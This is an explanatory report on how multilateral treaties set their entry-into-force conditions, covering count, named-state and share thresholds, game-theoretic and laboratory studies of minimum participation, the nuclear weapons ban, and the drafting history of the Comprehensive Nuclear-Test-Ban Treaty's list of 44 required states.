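# Entry-into-force conditions that make a treaty wait for particular states

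## What an entry-into-force condition is and the forms it takes

A multilateral treaty is a written agreement among several states under international law. Usually, some of the governments that negotiate one ratify it within months, others take a decade, and a few never ratify it. The treaty therefore needs a rule for when it starts to bind the states that have consented, which lawyers call its entry into force. The entry-into-force condition is the clause that sets how many states, or which ones, must consent before the treaty binds anyone.

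That clause can greatly affect when a treaty takes effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 with a list of 44 states that must all ratify it first, and thirty years later it is still not in force. The Paris Agreement on climate change needed 55 parties accounting for 55 per cent of global greenhouse gas emissions. The UN climate secretariat's status page, *Paris Agreement* (UNFCCC), gives 4 November 2016 as the date the agreement entered into force, less than eleven months after its adoption.

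### From adopted text to binding treaty

Most of the rules come from the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a treaty about how states make treaties. Negotiators first adopt the text, either by the consent of every state that drew it up or, at an international conference, by a vote of two thirds of the states present and voting. Adoption settles the wording but does not bind any state to the treaty's main obligations. A few clauses do take effect at adoption, including the entry-into-force condition (Article 24(4)), which could not govern how the treaty comes into force if it had no legal effect until then.

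Signature comes next, and for most multilateral treaties it is only a first step. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Handbook*, a practical guide for governments, a state that signs subject to ratification takes on no positive obligations under the treaty. However, Article 18 of the Vienna Convention requires it to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to join.

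The word "ratification" covers two different acts. Domestically, a government obtains whatever approval its constitution requires, often a vote in parliament, and passes any laws it needs to comply with the treaty. Internationally, the head of state, head of government or foreign minister signs a document expressing consent to be bound, and the government delivers it to the depositary, the state or official that keeps the treaty's papers. A state counts towards the entry-into-force condition only after this delivery, called deposit, even if its parliament has already approved the treaty. There is generally no deadline for either act. Acceptance, approval and accession (the single-step route for a state that never signed) have the same legal effect as ratification, and "ratification" is a convenient word for all of them.

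The depositary also keeps the count and announces when states have met the condition. The UN Secretary-General does this for more than 550 treaties. After the announcement, there is usually a waiting period before the treaty binds anyone. The United Nations' *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties Handbook* (2003), the standard guide to drafting such clauses, puts the usual wait at between thirty days and twelve months. This gives governments time to bring their domestic laws into effect and the depositary time to notify them. When the period ends, each state that has ratified changes from what the Vienna Convention calls a "contracting state" to a "party".

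The high seas biodiversity agreement of 2023 (BBNJ, for "biodiversity beyond national jurisdiction"), which protects marine life in waters outside any country's jurisdiction, recently went through the whole sequence. Governments adopted it on 19 June 2023 and, according to the United Nations, could sign it from 20 September 2023 to 20 September 2025. Palau deposited the first ratification on 22 January 2024. The sixtieth, which met the agreement's threshold, came on 19 September 2025, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development's *With 60 Ratifications, BBNJ Agreement to Enter into Force in January 2026* (2025). After a 120-day waiting period, the agreement entered into force on 17 January 2026.

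States that join later also have to wait. Armenia ratified on 25 February 2026, and the agreement binds it from 27 March, thirty days later, according to *Agreement under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea* in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database. This wait affects only Armenia, whereas the 120-day wait delayed the agreement for every party.

### The default rule

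States may set whatever condition they like. If they don't set one in the treaty or agree on one in some other way, Article 24(2) of the Vienna Convention provides that the treaty enters into force once all the negotiating states, meaning those that took part in drawing up and adopting the text, have consented to be bound. Under this default, any negotiating state could keep the treaty from binding the others by doing nothing.

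Unanimity may be workable for a small group of states. The United Nations handbook on final clauses gives the example of the 1957 treaty that founded the European Economic Community, which had six members. Unanimity is close to unworkable for treaties open to all states, and the handbook reports that the default rule has never applied to any treaty deposited with the Secretary-General. The rule is useful to drafters as a baseline, since every condition below relaxes unanimity. The conditions differ in which states, if any, can still delay entry into force for the others.

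### Counting, naming and measuring

A count condition requires a set number of ratifications, whichever states they come from. The high seas agreement has only a count condition. Article 68(1), reproduced in the United Nations' *Chapter XXI Law of the Sea*, brings it into force "120 days after the date of deposit of the sixtieth instrument". Germany, Canada and Australia, three states with large interests at sea, deposited their ratifications only in September 2026, in the week when the agreement passed 100 parties, according to High Seas Alliance's *The High Seas Treaty reaches 100 parties* (2026). By then it had been in force for eight months. It also entered into force without the United States, which had signed but not ratified, and Russia, which had done neither, according to NE Herald's *A new UN Treaty could change the world's oceans forever* (January 2026).

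A treaty can require any number of ratifications. A 1956 convention against slavery needed two, the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control forty, and the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court sixty. Drafters choose a high number to make sure of broad acceptance before the treaty starts, but the number is a poor guide to how long the wait will be. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the parent treaty of the high seas agreement, also needed sixty ratifications and then a further twelve months. Governments concluded it in 1982, and it entered into force in 1994. The high seas agreement entered into force thirty-one months after its adoption.

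A named-state condition requires ratification by particular states that the treaty lists or otherwise identifies. Article XIV of the test-ban treaty, in the Centre for International Law's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (1996), calls for ratification "by all States listed in Annex 2". A treaty can also identify a state by describing it. The 1983 statutes of the International Centre for Genetic Engineering and Biotechnology required 24 ratifications, "including the Host State of the Centre". Only one state could fit that description, and founding the laboratory would have made little sense without the country where it was to be located.

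A share condition requires members to account together for a set percentage of some quantity. The 1989 terms of reference of the International Copper Study Group took effect definitively once the states that had accepted them accounted for "at least 80 percent of trade in copper". They set no minimum number of states. The equivalent 2001 document for jute required 60 percent of trade.

Many treaties combine forms, and the United Nations handbook on final clauses collects some odd specimens:

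| Treaty | Number of ratifications | What else the condition required |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol to the European air pollution convention, 1984 | 19, all from within the protocol's area | These members' rates of contribution to the UN budget add up to more than 40 per cent |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, 1987 | 11 | Members represent two thirds of 1986 world consumption of the controlled chemicals |
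| University for Peace agreement, 1982 | 10 | Members come from more than one continent |
| European combined transport agreement, 1991 | 8 | Transport lines link at least four of the members without a break |
| International Cocoa Agreement, 2001 | 5 exporting countries, plus importers | Exporters hold 80 per cent of listed exports, importers 60 per cent of listed imports |

The requirements in the second column usually reflect what the drafters feared. A transport network is less useful if it has gaps. Commodity agreements need both buyers and sellers, so the cocoa clause sets a percentage for each. Under the regional limit in the air pollution protocol, Canada and the United States could ratify, but their ratifications did not count towards the nineteen required.

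When an entry-into-force condition has two parts, exceeding one does not make up for falling short on the other. The Ballast Water Management Convention, which covers the water ships carry for stability, required ratification by at least 30 states whose merchant fleets together made up at least 35 per cent of world tonnage. Early in 2016 ECO Magazine reported that 47 states had ratified, but their fleets made up only 34.35 per cent, so the convention was still not in force.

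### Who can hold a treaty up

These forms can be compared by their blocking groups and required states. A blocking group is a set of states without which the others cannot meet the condition. A required state is one that forms a blocking group by itself, whether or not the treaty names it.

Under the Vienna Convention's default rule, every negotiating state is a required state, while the test-ban treaty's condition makes 44 states required. A condition that only sets a number of ratifications normally makes no particular state required. The high seas agreement, for example, needs 60 ratifications. If the pool is the 193 members of the United Nations, 134 of them would have to stay out to keep the agreement from entering into force, and no government could realistically organise that.

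Share conditions are harder to read, because the power to block depends on figures that may not appear in the clause. Suppose the threshold is T per cent and the states that stay out hold B per cent of the quantity. The rest can reach at most 100 − B, so the condition fails whenever

100 − B < T, which is the same as B > 100 − T.

The copper agreement's threshold is 80 per cent of the trade, so states holding more than 20 per cent could block entry into force. Any single state above 20 per cent would be a required state, even though the text does not name it. The jute agreement's threshold is 60 per cent, so blocking requires more than 40 per cent. The ballast water treaty's threshold was 35 per cent of tonnage, so blocking required more than 65 per cent, and the states that had not joined held 65.65 per cent.

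The air pollution protocol required a share that "exceeds forty per cent", whereas most clauses say "at least". States with exactly 60 per cent can therefore block entry into force by staying out, but under "at least" they would need slightly more.

### Conditions that do something else

An entry-into-force condition keeps the whole treaty from binding anyone until it is met. Many treaties also contain clauses that a later event activates. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights allows a state to depart from some of its provisions in a public emergency. According to the United Nations *Treaty Handbook*, the state must immediately tell the other parties, through the Secretary-General, which provisions it is departing from and why. The covenant already binds the state when the emergency begins, so the emergency changes only the state's obligations under it. Such clauses raise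 separate problems, including who declares the event and who can dispute it, which are outside the scope of this report.

An entry-into-force condition applies only once. If withdrawals later reduce the number of parties below the original minimum, the treaty remains in force unless its text provides otherwise. A drafter who wants the treaty to lapse when an important member leaves has to write a separate clause.

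### The choices in order

Someone drafting a condition faces a series of decisions, and it helps to take them in order because each narrows the next.

1. Should the obligations wait at all? If the first few members lose nothing by starting without the rest, a low count is enough. The slavery convention could begin with two states because neither of them needed a third to stop first.

2. If they should wait, for whom? The United Nations handbook on final clauses gives three usual reasons for insisting on particular states: they have significant interests in the subject, they will pay much of the cost, or the treaty cannot work without them. It also warns that such requirements normally delay entry into force. The drafter can then reach those states by listing them, by describing them or by setting a share high enough that the others cannot meet it without them.

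3. How will the depositary measure? The Montreal Protocol's condition turned on "estimated global consumption" of the controlled chemicals, and the text never defined it. The Secretary-General announced entry into force only after obtaining confirmation, from information the parties provided, that the ratifications were sufficient. That came in time for the planned date of 1 January 1989, but a party with a motive to dispute the figures would have had an opening. The copper and jute documents avoided this by printing each state's share in an annex. Counts have a smaller trap of the same kind: when the European Union ratifies alongside its members, the clause should state that its ratification is not an extra one.

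4. What applies in the meantime? The duty not to defeat a treaty's purpose is thin, and for a state that has ratified, Article 18 of the Vienna Convention attaches a proviso that entry into force "is not unduly delayed". States can agree to more. The high seas agreement let any state apply it provisionally before entry into force by notifying the depositary in writing, as United Nations' *Benefits of becoming party to the BBNJ Agreement* explains.

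5. How do the willing states get out of a deadlock? The International Tropical Timber Agreement of 2006 had a second, lower set of thresholds. If producers with 60 per cent of the producer votes and consumers with 60 per cent of imports had not joined by 1 February 2008, then 50 per cent of each, with fewer governments, would bring it into force provisionally at any time in the following six months. The 2001 cocoa agreement took another route. If its percentages remained out of reach on 1 September 2002, the Secretary-General had to call a meeting of the governments that had ratified or agreed to apply it provisionally, and those governments could put it into force among themselves, in whole or in part.

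## Deciding whether obligations should wait for particular states

A government can stop torturing prisoners whether or not its neighbours do, so a treaty against torture can start with few members. A treaty limiting fishing fleets or missiles is harder to start with few members, because each member gives something up and what it gets in return depends on other states. The more that return depends on other states, the stronger the case for making the obligations wait until those states join.

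### What waiting protects

The most obvious reason to wait is rivalry, because a state that cuts its catch or its arsenal while a competitor does not may end up worse off than without a treaty. An entry-into-force condition lets it ratify first without that risk. The 1946 whaling convention needed six ratifications, and Kohnz (2006) notes in *Ratification quotas in international agreements* that these had to include the Netherlands, Norway, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. Norway could ratify knowing that the convention would not restrict its whalers before it restricted the British and Soviet fleets.

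Restricting a polluting industry in member states may also lead some factories to reopen in countries outside the treaty. Members then pay for a reduction in pollution that is partly offset elsewhere. Economists call this leakage.

Making a treaty wait for particular states also prevents those states from benefiting without joining. A state whose ratification is not required may stay out and still enjoy most of what the others achieve. If a required state refuses to ratify, however, the treaty cannot enter into force, and that state loses the treaty's benefits along with everyone else.

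Sometimes the reason for waiting is purely financial. A draft protocol before UNCITRAL, the United Nations' commission on international trade law, would enter into force only once it has at least twenty members and the contributions they would owe reach a minimum total.

### What waiting costs

Until a treaty takes effect, any inspectors it provides for have no right to enter, and the states that have ratified it cannot learn from practice which of its rules work.

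A treaty in force may also attract states that had held off joining, as the high seas agreement perhaps did with Germany, Canada and Australia, though they might well have ratified anyway. Waiting gives leverage to the states that matter most, because a required state can ask for money or an exemption in exchange for ratifying, or block the treaty by doing nothing. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change avoided being blocked this way when it entered into force without the United States.

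How much a partial start achieves depends on which states are in it. Singer and Musacchio (2010), in *Model of an International Environmental Agreement Among Asymmetric Nations*, simulated a treaty under which states remove dead satellites from orbit. They tested all 4,096 possible memberships among twelve spacefaring nations or groups of nations, looking for those that no member would want to leave and no outsider would want to join. The best of these had six members and achieved 46 per cent of the removals that all twelve would have made together. The six included the three largest launchers, which together accounted for about 64 per cent of launches. The result assumes that members pay each other to even out the burden, and the cost figures are rough, so the 46 per cent is an illustration of what half the states can do rather than a forecast.

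### Ten states and one treaty

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose ten equal states have agreed on a text. Joining lowers a state's payoff by 4, and each member's restraint raises the payoff of all ten states by 1, including those that stay out. With s members, each member's net payoff is s − 4 and each outsider's is s.

If the treaty has no condition, a state that joins gives up 4 and gets back 1 from its own restraint. Joining leaves it 3 worse off whatever the others do, so no state joins and each ends at 0. If all ten had joined, each would have gained 6.

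Now let the treaty bind nobody until a minimum number of states have ratified.

| Minimum | Members | Each member nets | Each outsider nets | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| Five | 5 | 1 | 5 | 30 |
| Nine | 9 | 5 | 9 | 54 |
| Ten | 10 | 6 | – | 60 |

If the treaty needs at least five members and five join, each nets 1 and would get 0 by dropping out, so all five stay. A sixth state would net 2 by joining but gets 5 by staying out, so it doesn't join. If the treaty needs all ten states, each nets 6 when they all join, and everyone gets 0 if any state refuses.

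The higher minimum also makes it safer to ratify. If all ten states must ratify, a state risks nothing by ratifying, because the treaty binds it only when the other nine have ratified as well. If only five must ratify, a state may ratify and then find that five others would have done so without it, which leaves it 3 worse off than if it had stayed out. Each state therefore has a reason to wait for others to ratify first, and the numbers don't determine which five will bear the burden.

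Leakage raises the number of members a treaty needs. Suppose that, as long as any state stays outside, extra activity elsewhere cancels half of the members' restraint. With five members, each gets a benefit of 2.5 at a cost of 4 and would be better off without the treaty. With eight, each breaks even. A drafter who expects leakage on that scale should not let the treaty enter into force with only five members.

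In this example, an early start puts no pressure on the holdouts, because the sixth state loses 3 by joining however many members there are. Something else has to make staying out harmful. Scott Barrett's *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), a standard book on environmental treaties, analyzes cases where this happens, such as when members restrict trade with non-members. Suppose each member's restrictions make an outsider lose 0.5. Once seven states are in, an outsider loses 3.5 by staying out, which is more than the 3 it would lose by joining, so the eighth, ninth and tenth join too. A minimum of seven is then enough to get all ten, and no single state can hold up the treaty.

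### Would the others really give up?

The minimum of ten works only if states believe it will be kept. Suppose nine have ratified and the tenth refuses. The nine would net 5 each by going ahead among themselves, so they have a strong motive to sign a second treaty with a minimum of nine. A tenth state that expects this will refuse, because it would get 9 by staying out instead of 6 by joining.

Economists disagree about how to model this moment. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) describes two traditions. In one, a state that leaves expects the others to carry on as a group, and the standard result is that only two or three states join. In the other, a single departure makes the agreement collapse, and full membership can last. A minimum of ten is an attempt to make the second assumption true by law.

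Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, explains why the first tradition gives such small numbers. A state that stays out saves the cost of cutting its emissions, but the members no longer consider the harm to it when they set their own emissions. In a common version of the model, that loss is large enough to keep at most three states in. Kohnz uses this result to defend the threat of collapse, arguing that if groups without a minimum stay that small, a failed treaty leaves almost nothing. The defence is reasonable, but it assumes that the nine cannot write a new minimum. In practice they can, though a new text may take years to negotiate and every government that has ratified the old one has to go back to its parliament.

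### One state that gains nothing

If one of the ten states instead gained nothing from anybody's restraint, it would lose 4 by joining, so it would refuse. With a minimum of ten, the treaty would not enter into force and the other nine would get 0. With a minimum of nine, they would still ratify and net 5 each.

If everyone knows which state gains nothing, the treaty can name the other nine as required states, and none of them can stay out without losing its gain of 5. But governments often don't know which state gains nothing. A state that does gain can claim that it doesn't, and it may hope to be the one outsider that the minimum allows.

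Suppose such a state thinks there is a probability h that one of the other nine will really refuse, and assume the rest ratify.

- If it ratifies, it nets 5 when there is a real refuser and 6 when there is not, which averages 6 − h.
- If it stays out, the treaty fails when there is a real refuser. Otherwise it nets 9 as the only outsider, which averages 9(1 − h).

Staying out is better whenever h is below 3/8. All ten governments can work this out, and if two of them stay out, the treaty fails. The temptation is strongest when a real refusal is unlikely, which is also when a drafter would think of the spare place as harmless insurance.

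### Failure at home

Many governments that want to ratify a treaty can't, because a parliament votes it down, a coalition collapses or an election comes at the wrong time. Suppose each required state has a 95 per cent chance of ratifying, independently of the others. If five states are required, the chance that all of them ratify is 0.95⁵, or 77 per cent. If 44 are required, as in the test-ban treaty, it is 0.95⁴⁴, or about 10 per cent. For an even chance that all 44 ratify, each would have to be 98.4 per cent likely to do so.

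If any 40 of the 44 states were enough, the chance of entry into force would rise from 10 to about 93 per cent. A condition that requires only a minimum number of ratifications, from any states, is even more robust. With 193 states and a minimum of 60, as in the high seas agreement, the treaty would enter into force more than 99 times in 100 even if each state had only a 40 per cent chance of ratifying.

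The allowance is worth less if states exploit it. In the ten-state example, where all ten gain, a minimum of ten succeeds 60 per cent of the time at these odds. A minimum of nine succeeds 91 per cent of the time if all ten governments try to ratify. But a state that expects the others to try does slightly better by standing aside (5.7 on average, against 5.3), and all nine others must then ratify. The chance of success drops to 63 per cent, and the expected total for the ten states is a little lower than with a minimum of ten. Kohnz derives the general rule for states that ratify in turn. If a willing state uses the allowance to stand aside as soon as it can, lowering the minimum from all N states to N − 1 raises the expected total only if each state's chance of being willing is below (N − 1)/N, which is 90 per cent for ten states.

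Independence is the weakest part of these calculations, and it hides several things.

States' decisions on ratification tend to be linked. Allies follow a leading state, and a war or a scandal can change many parliaments' minds in the same month. If the 44 states always made the same decision, the chance that all would ratify would be 95 per cent instead of 10. Rivalry can have the opposite effect. Two rivals may both favour the treaty, but if each will ratify only after the other has done so, neither will ratify.

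States also differ in how likely they are to ratify. The chance that all the listed states ratify cannot exceed the chance that the least willing one does. If 43 states are certain to ratify and one has a 10 per cent chance, the chance that all 44 ratify is 10 per cent. Identifying the least willing state therefore matters more to a drafter than knowing the average chance.

The odds also depend on the clause, because a government that knows its refusal would end the treaty may try harder to win approval at home, or may demand more in return. A failed vote is rarely final, since a later parliament can vote again. The 10 per cent figure illustrates the risk of long lists but is a poor guide to any particular treaty.

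### Setting the minimum without knowing who gains

Negotiators usually fix the minimum before they know how each state will see its interests when it comes to ratify. Black, Levi and de Meza (1993) studied this problem for a climate treaty in *Creating a good atmosphere*. They found that the best ratification level is fairly robust to changes in circumstances, and that having more countries may improve a treaty's prospects. However, Kohnz, who builds on their work, reports that the level in their simulations did depend on how the gains were distributed among states, which is probably what drafters know least about.

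Kohnz's model has two types of state, one keen and one more reluctant. Each state knows its own type but can only guess at the others'. Whether obligations should wait for particular states depends on whether the reluctant type would rather see every state restrained than none.

If the reluctant type of state would join on some terms, the best minimum number of ratifications is all of the states, because each then knows that the treaty needs it. This may not hold where the keen states would restrain themselves even without the treaty, since the reluctant ones then lose less if it fails. If the reluctant type will not join on any terms, the best minimum is the lowest one at which the keen states still bother to ratify. A higher minimum only adds to the risk of failure, while a lower one leads keen states to hold back because they expect enough others to ratify.

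One of Kohnz's examples has the same stakes as the ten-state treaty, but with seven states, each equally likely to be keen or never to join. A minimum of five is too low. A keen state that ratifies has a 15/64 chance of being the deciding fifth, in which case it gains 1. It has a 7/64 chance that at least five others ratify anyway, in which case it loses 3 by ratifying. The expected loss is larger than the expected gain, so keen states stay out. A minimum of six gives them enough reason to ratify. But the chance that at least six of the seven are keen is only 1/16, so the treaty usually fails even with the best of these simple minimums.

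Real governments ratify one after another and can watch each other. When states ratify in turn in Kohnz's model, early states leave ratification to later ones, and if some states will never join, the expected total is lower than when all decide at once. The model also predicts that ratification stops once the treaty reaches its minimum. The high seas agreement needed 60 ratifications and passed 100. Many states must therefore gain something from membership itself, or from being seen to join, that the model leaves out.

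All states may agree to a minimum even though it lets some of them ride free. *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties* (Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice 2003; journal version 2009) adds an earlier stage to the game, in which the states choose the minimum themselves. Only some states then join, held together by a binding minimum, but even those that do not intend to sign support the rule because they benefit from it. In the ten-state example, a state that plans to stay out gets 5 from a treaty with a minimum of five and nothing from a treaty without one. A state's support for such a clause during negotiations is therefore weak evidence that it will ratify.

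### Tests in the laboratory

McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund (2011), in *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, had 72 people play twenty rounds of a game of this kind in fixed groups of six. In each round, the players first voted on the minimum, seeing each other's votes as they came in, and the number with the most votes won. They then had a minute to decide whether to join. A running count showed how many others had joined or declined, so players could tell when the outcome depended on their decision.

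Each player started a round with 10 points and contributed all 10 if they joined a successful group. In the basic version, each member's contribution gave each of the six players 4.5 points. In half of the six-player groups, this held for all six contributions, so full membership was best and left everyone with 27 points. In the other half, contributions after the third added nothing, so three members were enough. Those three members each ended with 13.5 points, while the three outsiders each had 23.5.

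A player who cares only about points should vote for six in the first case and three in the second, and should join whenever the outcome depends on it. The groups that needed everyone came close to this:

| | All six needed | Three enough |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which the best minimum won the vote | 72% | 49% |
| Success rate once it had won | 95% | 47% |
| Rounds in which any group formed | 85% | 47.5% |
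| Share of the maximum possible earnings | 87.5% | 68.7% |

Players often refused to join when the minimum was three. That minimum won the vote 59 times, but the group then failed to form in 31 of them. In 18 of those failures, the player who blocked the group had voted for three in the same round. McEvoy and colleagues attribute this to a dislike of unequal outcomes. A member gains 3.5 points over having no group, but three other players end up 10 points ahead for doing nothing. Some players preferred a minimum of six, which wasted contributions but left no free riders, and full groups formed almost as often as groups of three. The 68.7 per cent is also less impressive than it looks, because a group that did nothing would have earned 54 per cent in the basic version.

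The 87.5 per cent for groups that needed everyone is higher than the 22 to 60.5 per cent reported in earlier experiments with similar incentives but no minimum. But those experiments had different players, and McEvoy and colleagues ran no groups of their own without a minimum. They also had only three groups in each of their four treatments. Unlike governments in a treaty with a long list of required states, their players had no parliaments to persuade, knew the payoffs exactly and got a new round a few minutes after every failure.

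Later work points the same way. When a second version of the experiment reshuffled the groups between rounds, players again often blocked groups that would have let others free-ride. In a separate experiment, relaxing a rule of unanimity to one of partial participation did not increase the number of institutions that groups set up, which suggests that a lower minimum is not always easier to reach. Agreements that do not need everybody give each player a reason to opt out, and subjects in McEvoy's *Not It* did so more quickly when the reward for being outside was larger. The spare place in the ten-state example gives states the same incentive to opt out first.

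If governments react at all like these players, a condition that visibly excuses a rich competitor may fail even where every member would gain. Many environmental agreements, as Barrett documents, require full or very high participation even where fewer members would be enough. McEvoy and colleagues suggest that a concern for fairness may be the reason.

### What the record of real treaties adds

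Laboratory experiments can show how people respond to a minimum participation rule, but not whether such a rule changes what governments do, and there is little evidence on that question. *Reaching for the Threshold* (2025), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, argues that these rules aid ratification because states are reluctant to join when they are unsure whether others will cooperate. This is difficult to test statistically because drafters choose the rule with the likely members in mind, so treaties with high minimums differ from those with low minimums in many other ways.

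In an undergraduate paper, *Explaining Variations in Treaty Entry into Force Thresholds*, Diallo (2014) sorted 74 treaties by whether they needed only a number of ratifications or also required particular states or groups of states. Only one of the 21 human rights treaties had the additional requirement. This fits the idea that states wait for each other when their obligations depend on each other, although it shows only what drafters believe, not whether they are right.

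Drafters can also weaken a treaty's obligations to attract reluctant states, instead of making entry into force wait for them. Harstad describes models in which a shallow agreement attracts enough extra members to do more good than a deep one. The ratification record gives this only limited support. *On Commitment Levels and Compliance Mechanisms*, a statistical study of global environmental agreements, found that more specific obligations had only a small and statistically insignificant negative effect on participation, and that monitoring and enforcement had no significant effect. Promises of assistance to members had a substantial positive effect. Drafters who want a reluctant state to join may therefore do better to offer it help than to weaken the text or make everyone else wait for it.

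### The nuclear weapons ban

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is the clearest recent example of a treaty designed to start without the states that matter most. It bans its members from developing, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. At a United Nations conference in July 2017, 122 states voted for the text. None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part. The treaty needed 50 ratifications, which could come from any states. Honduras deposited the fiftieth in October 2020, and the treaty entered into force on 22 January 2021. No nuclear-armed state has joined it.

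The treaty's supporters could start early because nearly all of them had already given up nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, so the ban exposed them to no new rivals. In return they got a working institution. At their first meeting, in Vienna in 2022, the members gave any nuclear-armed state that joins up to ten years to destroy its weapons, and they set up a scientific advisory group. They have also begun work on helping people harmed by nuclear use and testing. If the treaty had required all nine nuclear-armed states to ratify, none of this would exist, and any one of them could have prevented it by not ratifying.

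The case against is that the treaty has not removed a single warhead. In the terms of the ten-state example, its members take on almost no burden and contribute almost nothing to reducing arsenals, since the nine nuclear-armed states would have to do that. Supporters hope that a legal ban will stigmatise the weapons and so make it harder to stay outside the treaty. The United States, the United Kingdom and France declared on the day of the vote in 2017 that they never intended to join. In October 2020, with the fiftieth ratification close, the United States wrote to governments that had ratified and urged them to withdraw. *Distributional Conflict Between Powerful States and International Treaty Ratification* argues that powerful states that prefer the status quo can be expected to discourage others from ratifying. Starting early over their objections therefore invites a campaign against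 the treaty alongside the campaign for it.

It is also unclear how much of the stigma depends on the treaty being in force. In a review of treaties' effects summarised by Democracy Without Borders, the treaties that made a difference did so through norms and socialisation. Studies of entry into force itself found no effect. If that holds for the ban, most of its influence could have come from the negotiation and the vote, and the low minimum mainly made the meetings and programmes possible. A required-state clause would have achieved less.

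The approach works less well for the states in between. NATO members rely on American nuclear weapons for their defence, so joining would require a real sacrifice while their rivals stayed armed, and none has joined. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took a middle course. Its entry into force required ratification by the United States, the United Kingdom, the Soviet Union and forty other states, but not by France or China, which were also nuclear-armed by then. It entered into force in 1970, and France and China joined in 1992.

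## Listing the required states by name: the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty

The ban on nuclear test explosions that governments negotiated in the 1990s cannot enter into force until 44 listed states ratify it, and it still lacks nine of those ratifications. Governments could have let some nuclear-armed states join later, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did.

### What Article XIV requires

Under Article XIV(1), the treaty enters into force 180 days after all 44 listed states have deposited their ratifications, but no sooner than two years after it opened for signature on 24 September 1996. No ratifications are required from other states, so the 44 could bring the treaty into force among themselves.

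The names are in Annex 2. Its heading, in the copy of the treaty on the Centre for International Law's website, sets out the test that produced them. A state is on the list if it meets both of these requirements:

- It was a member of the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva body that negotiated the treaty, on 18 June 1996, and it formally took part in that year's session.
- It appears in the first table of either of two publications by the International Atomic Energy Agency: the April 1996 edition of *Nuclear Power Reactors in the World* or the December 1995 edition of *Nuclear Research Reactors in the World*.

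The dates and the wording determined which states could hold up the treaty. The Conference admitted 23 new members, including Israel and North Korea, on 17 June 1996, one day before the cut-off. With an earlier cut-off, neither of those two would be a required state. *Unfinished Business*, Johnson's (2009) history of the negotiations, explains that the test also requires participation because this excluded Yugoslavia and Iraq. Yugoslavia could not take its seat during the wars of its break-up, and the United States did not want Saddam Hussein to be able to threaten not to ratify.

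The list is also fixed, so it does not change when a state builds its first reactor or dismantles its last one. Annex 2 still lists Zaire, which was renamed the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 1997.

The treaty has no waiver for this requirement. After three years, the states that have ratified may hold conferences on speeding up ratification, but these conferences cannot remove a state from the list or bring the treaty into force without it. States cannot use the amendment procedure to change the requirement either, because only parties can use it and there are no parties until the treaty enters into force.

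### The formulas on the table

Negotiations began in January 1994, and for more than two years the delegations gave the entry-into-force clause little attention. They expected to settle it easily at the end, as had happened with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which required ratification by any 65 states. Johnson reported on the talks from Geneva for a group of British organisations and later interviewed several of the ambassadors. She had earlier coordinated Greenpeace's campaign for a test ban, and she thinks the clause was a mistake, so her record of who proposed what is more reliable than her judgement of what would have happened under a different clause.

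| Proposed by | Condition |
|---|---|
| Japan | 30 ratifications from any states |
| Australia, Indonesia | 60 ratifications from any states |
| Sweden | 40 ratifications, including the five recognised nuclear powers |
| United Kingdom and France, at first | All members of the Conference on Disarmament |
| Russia | 65 ratifications, including every state with nuclear reactors or a nuclear research programme |
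| China | All members of the Conference, plus every state with nuclear power stations or reactors |
| United States | 95 per cent of a list of states |
| United States, as an alternative | A list, which a conference could waive after two years if the five nuclear powers had ratified |
| Australia, for a time | A list, which each ratifying state could waive for itself |

The five recognised nuclear powers are the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows to keep their weapons for now. Almost every other state had given up nuclear weapons under that treaty. The main exceptions were India, Israel and Pakistan, which had nuclear programmes and had not joined. A test ban would put new limits on these eight states and hardly any others, and all the delegations knew that the long lists were meant to include them.

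On 4 March 1996 the British delegation suggested a condition covering only states that had nuclear facilities and that no treaty barred from acquiring nuclear weapons. These were the five recognised nuclear powers plus India, Israel and Pakistan. Japan and South Africa feared that such a clause would treat the latter three as legitimate nuclear powers. Egypt and other Arab states opposed anything that might legitimise Israel's position. Israel was willing to be on a list of more than forty states but not on a list of eight, because it has never admitted to having nuclear weapons.

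The negotiators therefore needed a neutral-looking test that would include the eight without singling them out. They used the reactor tables, which added 36 other states to the list. All of those 36 have ratified except Egypt, Iran and North Korea. A third of the states whose ratification is still missing are therefore on the list because of the way the drafters disguised its purpose. Including North Korea turned out to be useful, since it later left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and began testing.

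### Who insisted, and why

The United Kingdom, Russia and China pressed hardest for a clause that bound India, Israel and Pakistan, and they had different reasons.

The British ambassador, Michael Weston, argued that the treaty was mainly a measure against the spread of nuclear weapons and that requiring only a set number of ratifications would not guarantee that the states of concern joined. He also said at one point that Pakistan could safely join under a strict condition, because the treaty would not bind it before India joined, and that India would then hate being the only one outside. China did not want India to gain the status of a nuclear power or become a serious military rival. Russia's motives are less clear. Johnson suggests that it wanted to be sure that China would join, and saw the treaty as a way to put some legal limit on three states unlikely to join the Non-Proliferation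 Treaty.

Pakistan supported a strict clause because of India, and Egypt and several other Arab states did so because of Israel.

Most other governments preferred a looser condition, among them Australia, Canada, Germany, Japan, Mexico, much of the European Union and, by 1996, France. The United States would have accepted a requirement that the five nuclear powers and a number of other states ratify, but its delegation was preoccupied with the inspection rules and for a while used this clause as a bargaining chip. None of these governments organised support for an alternative until the last weeks of the negotiations.

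On 28 May 1996 the Dutch chairman, Jaap Ramaker, issued a draft that required ratification by the 37 states due to host a main seismic station or a radiation laboratory in the treaty's monitoring system. No delegation had formally proposed this condition. Ramaker later said he chose it for that reason, as a placeholder that would provoke the delegations into finding something better. Russia said it was satisfied with the clause and called it final, and China and Pakistan endorsed it.

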